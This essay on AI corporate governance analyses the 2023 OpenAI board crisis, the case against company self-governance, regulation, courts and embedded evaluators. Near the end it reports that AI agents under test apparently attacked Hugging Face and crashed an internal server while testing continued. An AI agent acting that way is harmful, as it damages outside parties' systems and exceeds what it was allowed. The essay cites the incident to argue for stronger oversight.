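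Monthly reports from the general counsel and the deployment safety board would have informed OpenAI's directors without going through Altman or alerting him. The directors had a right to inspect the company's records, but suddenly using it in October 2023 would have alerted him. In Aghion and Tirole's model, if a board's chance of understanding a decision rises from 20% to 60% while the executive's stays at 90%, the share of decisions in which the executive's choice prevails falls from 72% to 36%. With regular reports, the directors could have checked what Kwon had advised about GPT-4 Turbo and either dropped the complaint or published it with evidence. Of all the changes, this one had the best chance of altering the result because it would have worked before anyone had to choose sides, but its weakness is that Kwon also worked for Altman.

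Two or three employees who answered only to OpenAI's board could have checked the claims in Sutskever's memo in a week. Independent lawyers who already knew the company might have found something safer to publish than an unexplained accusation that Altman was not consistently candid. OpenAI still does not seem to have given its board this help. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has any staff to oversee the company, and Bret Taylor testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The foundation can afford such staff and lawyers, since $10 million a year would be 0.005% of the value of its shares.

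OpenAI's directors already had the votes to dismiss Altman, so making dismissal easier would not have helped them. Requiring notice and a hearing would have been fairer, but it would very likely have let Altman keep his job, because he needed to win over only one of the four directors who voted to remove him. A better rule might have let any three directors suspend the chief executive on full pay while an outside firm investigated. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could then have acted without Sutskever, who withdrew his support after three days. Employees might also have been less likely to see a suspension as a coup if it followed a written procedure. However, a minority of directors could use such a rule to harass a good chief executive.

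A board that chooses an emergency successor every year can discuss succession without anyone suspecting a plot. If OpenAI's board had done this, its directors would have found out in advance whether Murati was willing to take over against Altman's wishes, and might have avoided appointing two interim chief executives in three days. But Nvidia still took Huang back even though it had a willing and experienced interim chief executive in Colette Kress.

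*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a Harvard Law Review note, describes employees paid in stock as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about a social mission. If OpenAI had paid only cash, its staff would not have had the tender offer as a reason to oppose Altman's dismissal, but they would still have feared the company's collapse and resented the lack of an explanation. They would also have had less to lose by leaving, which would have made their threat to join Microsoft more credible. And OpenAI would have struggled to hire them, because its competitors paid in stock.

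**Outside enforcement.** The attorneys general could have gone to court in 2023 to protect the mission, but the staff's deadline was only days away. California has since obtained a right to 21 days' notice, but this might not have applied because it covers a change of control, a change of mission, weaker Class N rights and a move out of California, not the dismissal of a chief executive or the replacement of directors. Delaware's right to notice of "significant changes in corporate governance" might cover new directors. A mandatory wait could have strengthened the old board's bargaining position, because the directors could truthfully have said that they had no power to give in that week. OpenAI could also have lost many of its researchers as a result of the wait.

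### The argument that self-governance has failed

Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, drew a general conclusion from their experience. They wrote in The Economist that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Their case has roughly five steps:

1. Companies developing advanced AI have strong financial reasons to put profit ahead of the public.
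2. OpenAI was unusually well placed to resist, because its directors owed their duty to the mission.
3. When those directors used their authority, they lost.
4. They lost because of the financial pressure.
5. Safeguards inside other AI companies are therefore unreliable too, and governments need to regulate.

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. They rejected the former directors' account of OpenAI, relying on WilmerHale's review, but agreed that government regulation was essential. Their reply mainly defended Altman and did little to weaken the case against self-governance. If Altman had been as forthcoming with the old board as Taylor and Summers found him, the directors were wrong to dismiss him, but they would still have learned that they could not make a dismissal last.

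Few people would dispute the first and third steps. The second is partly right. OpenAI's directors had more formal authority over investors than almost any other board, but their board had six members, no way to break a tie and no staff, and nobody would have designed it that way. Fried told Gioino that people never looked at OpenAI's for-profit arm and decided that this was the best way to govern it. The board's failure is therefore weaker evidence about a structure that someone planned.

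The fourth step is the least certain. Employees were about to sell shares, and Microsoft was protecting a very large investment. But the directors had also refused to explain the dismissal, and many staff sincerely believed the company was about to collapse. If a well-prepared dismissal had failed, that would have been much stronger evidence that profit was to blame.

One company's failure is also limited evidence about a whole industry. Suppose someone starts out thinking that every possible failure rate for boards like OpenAI's is equally likely. After one failure in one attempt, Bayes's theorem gives a 90% chance that the true rate is between 22% and 97%, which rules out very little. But Toner and McCauley wrote "reliably", which makes their claim easier to support. If a fire alarm stays silent in its first fire, the building's owner doesn't know how often alarms of that model fail, but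 has good reason not to depend on them alone.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) adds a second case and gives a nearly opposite diagnosis. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in response, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

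Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where directors who distrusted Altman nearly ruined the investors, only for Altman to return and safety-minded researchers to leave. In their view, directors who answer to nobody may do too much as well as too little. The warning is useful, but their evidence is thin. They know of only three companies where such directors could seriously conflict with investors, and the third, Anthropic, has not had a crisis. The Ben & Jerry's arrangement also worked for about two decades without a public fight. Some researchers might also have left OpenAI whatever the board did, as Anthropic's founders had in 2020.

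Toner and McCauley's best argument for regulation is that even a perfect board protects the public only from its own company. If one company's directors give up a profitable product because it is dangerous, a competitor without such directors can sell it instead. This argument holds regardless of who was to blame in 2023, and it supports their conclusion better than the story of their defeat does.

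### Regulation, courts and resident evaluators

Regulation can apply to every competitor at once, and its penalties do not depend on whether a company's staff like their chief executive. If companies had been required to report their safety reviews to a regulator, it would have been easy to check whether OpenAI had skipped one for GPT-4 Turbo. But how well regulation works depends largely on who writes the standards. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, can penalize developers of the most advanced models for breaking their own published safety frameworks. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI then wrote a separate framework for legal compliance, with weaker promises than its existing one. For example, the new framework mostly leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally, and in it OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input. An enforceable promise can still be worth more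 than a generous voluntary one, but companies that write their own enforceable promises have reason to keep them narrow. Governments can also side with a chief executive against a board, as Trump did when he pressed Nvidia's board to take Huang back.

Courts can enforce duties that a board neglects. Disputes over California's agreement with OpenAI go to a court in San Francisco, and the attorney general can bring one without owning shares. At Anthropic, the public has no such representative. Under Delaware law, stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance profit and purpose if together they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, that was about 22,500 Anthropic shares. But the law protects directors whose decision was informed, disinterested and rational, and the stockholders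 most likely to sue are those who want more profit. Courts are also slow. Musk's case took almost two years to reach a verdict, and the jury found only that he had sued too late.

Evaluators who work inside a company can find problems sooner. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company is willing to host them without waiting for its competitors, but would slow the development of its most advanced models only as part of an industry-wide effort.

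The attack on Hugging Face suggests what such evaluators might catch. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. An outsider working at the company, with no stake in its schedule, might have pressed harder for a halt. Kolter's committee could have too, but only if someone at OpenAI had told its part-time members about the warning signs.

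Embedded evaluators resemble the examiners whom regulators station in banks, except that the company invites them in and can ask them to leave. They also study models and safety systems rather than executives, so in 2023 they might have discovered that a model had skipped its review, but not that Altman had given Sutskever a false account of McCauley's view of Toner. They would help a board most if they reported to its independent directors as well as to the managers whose work they were checking.
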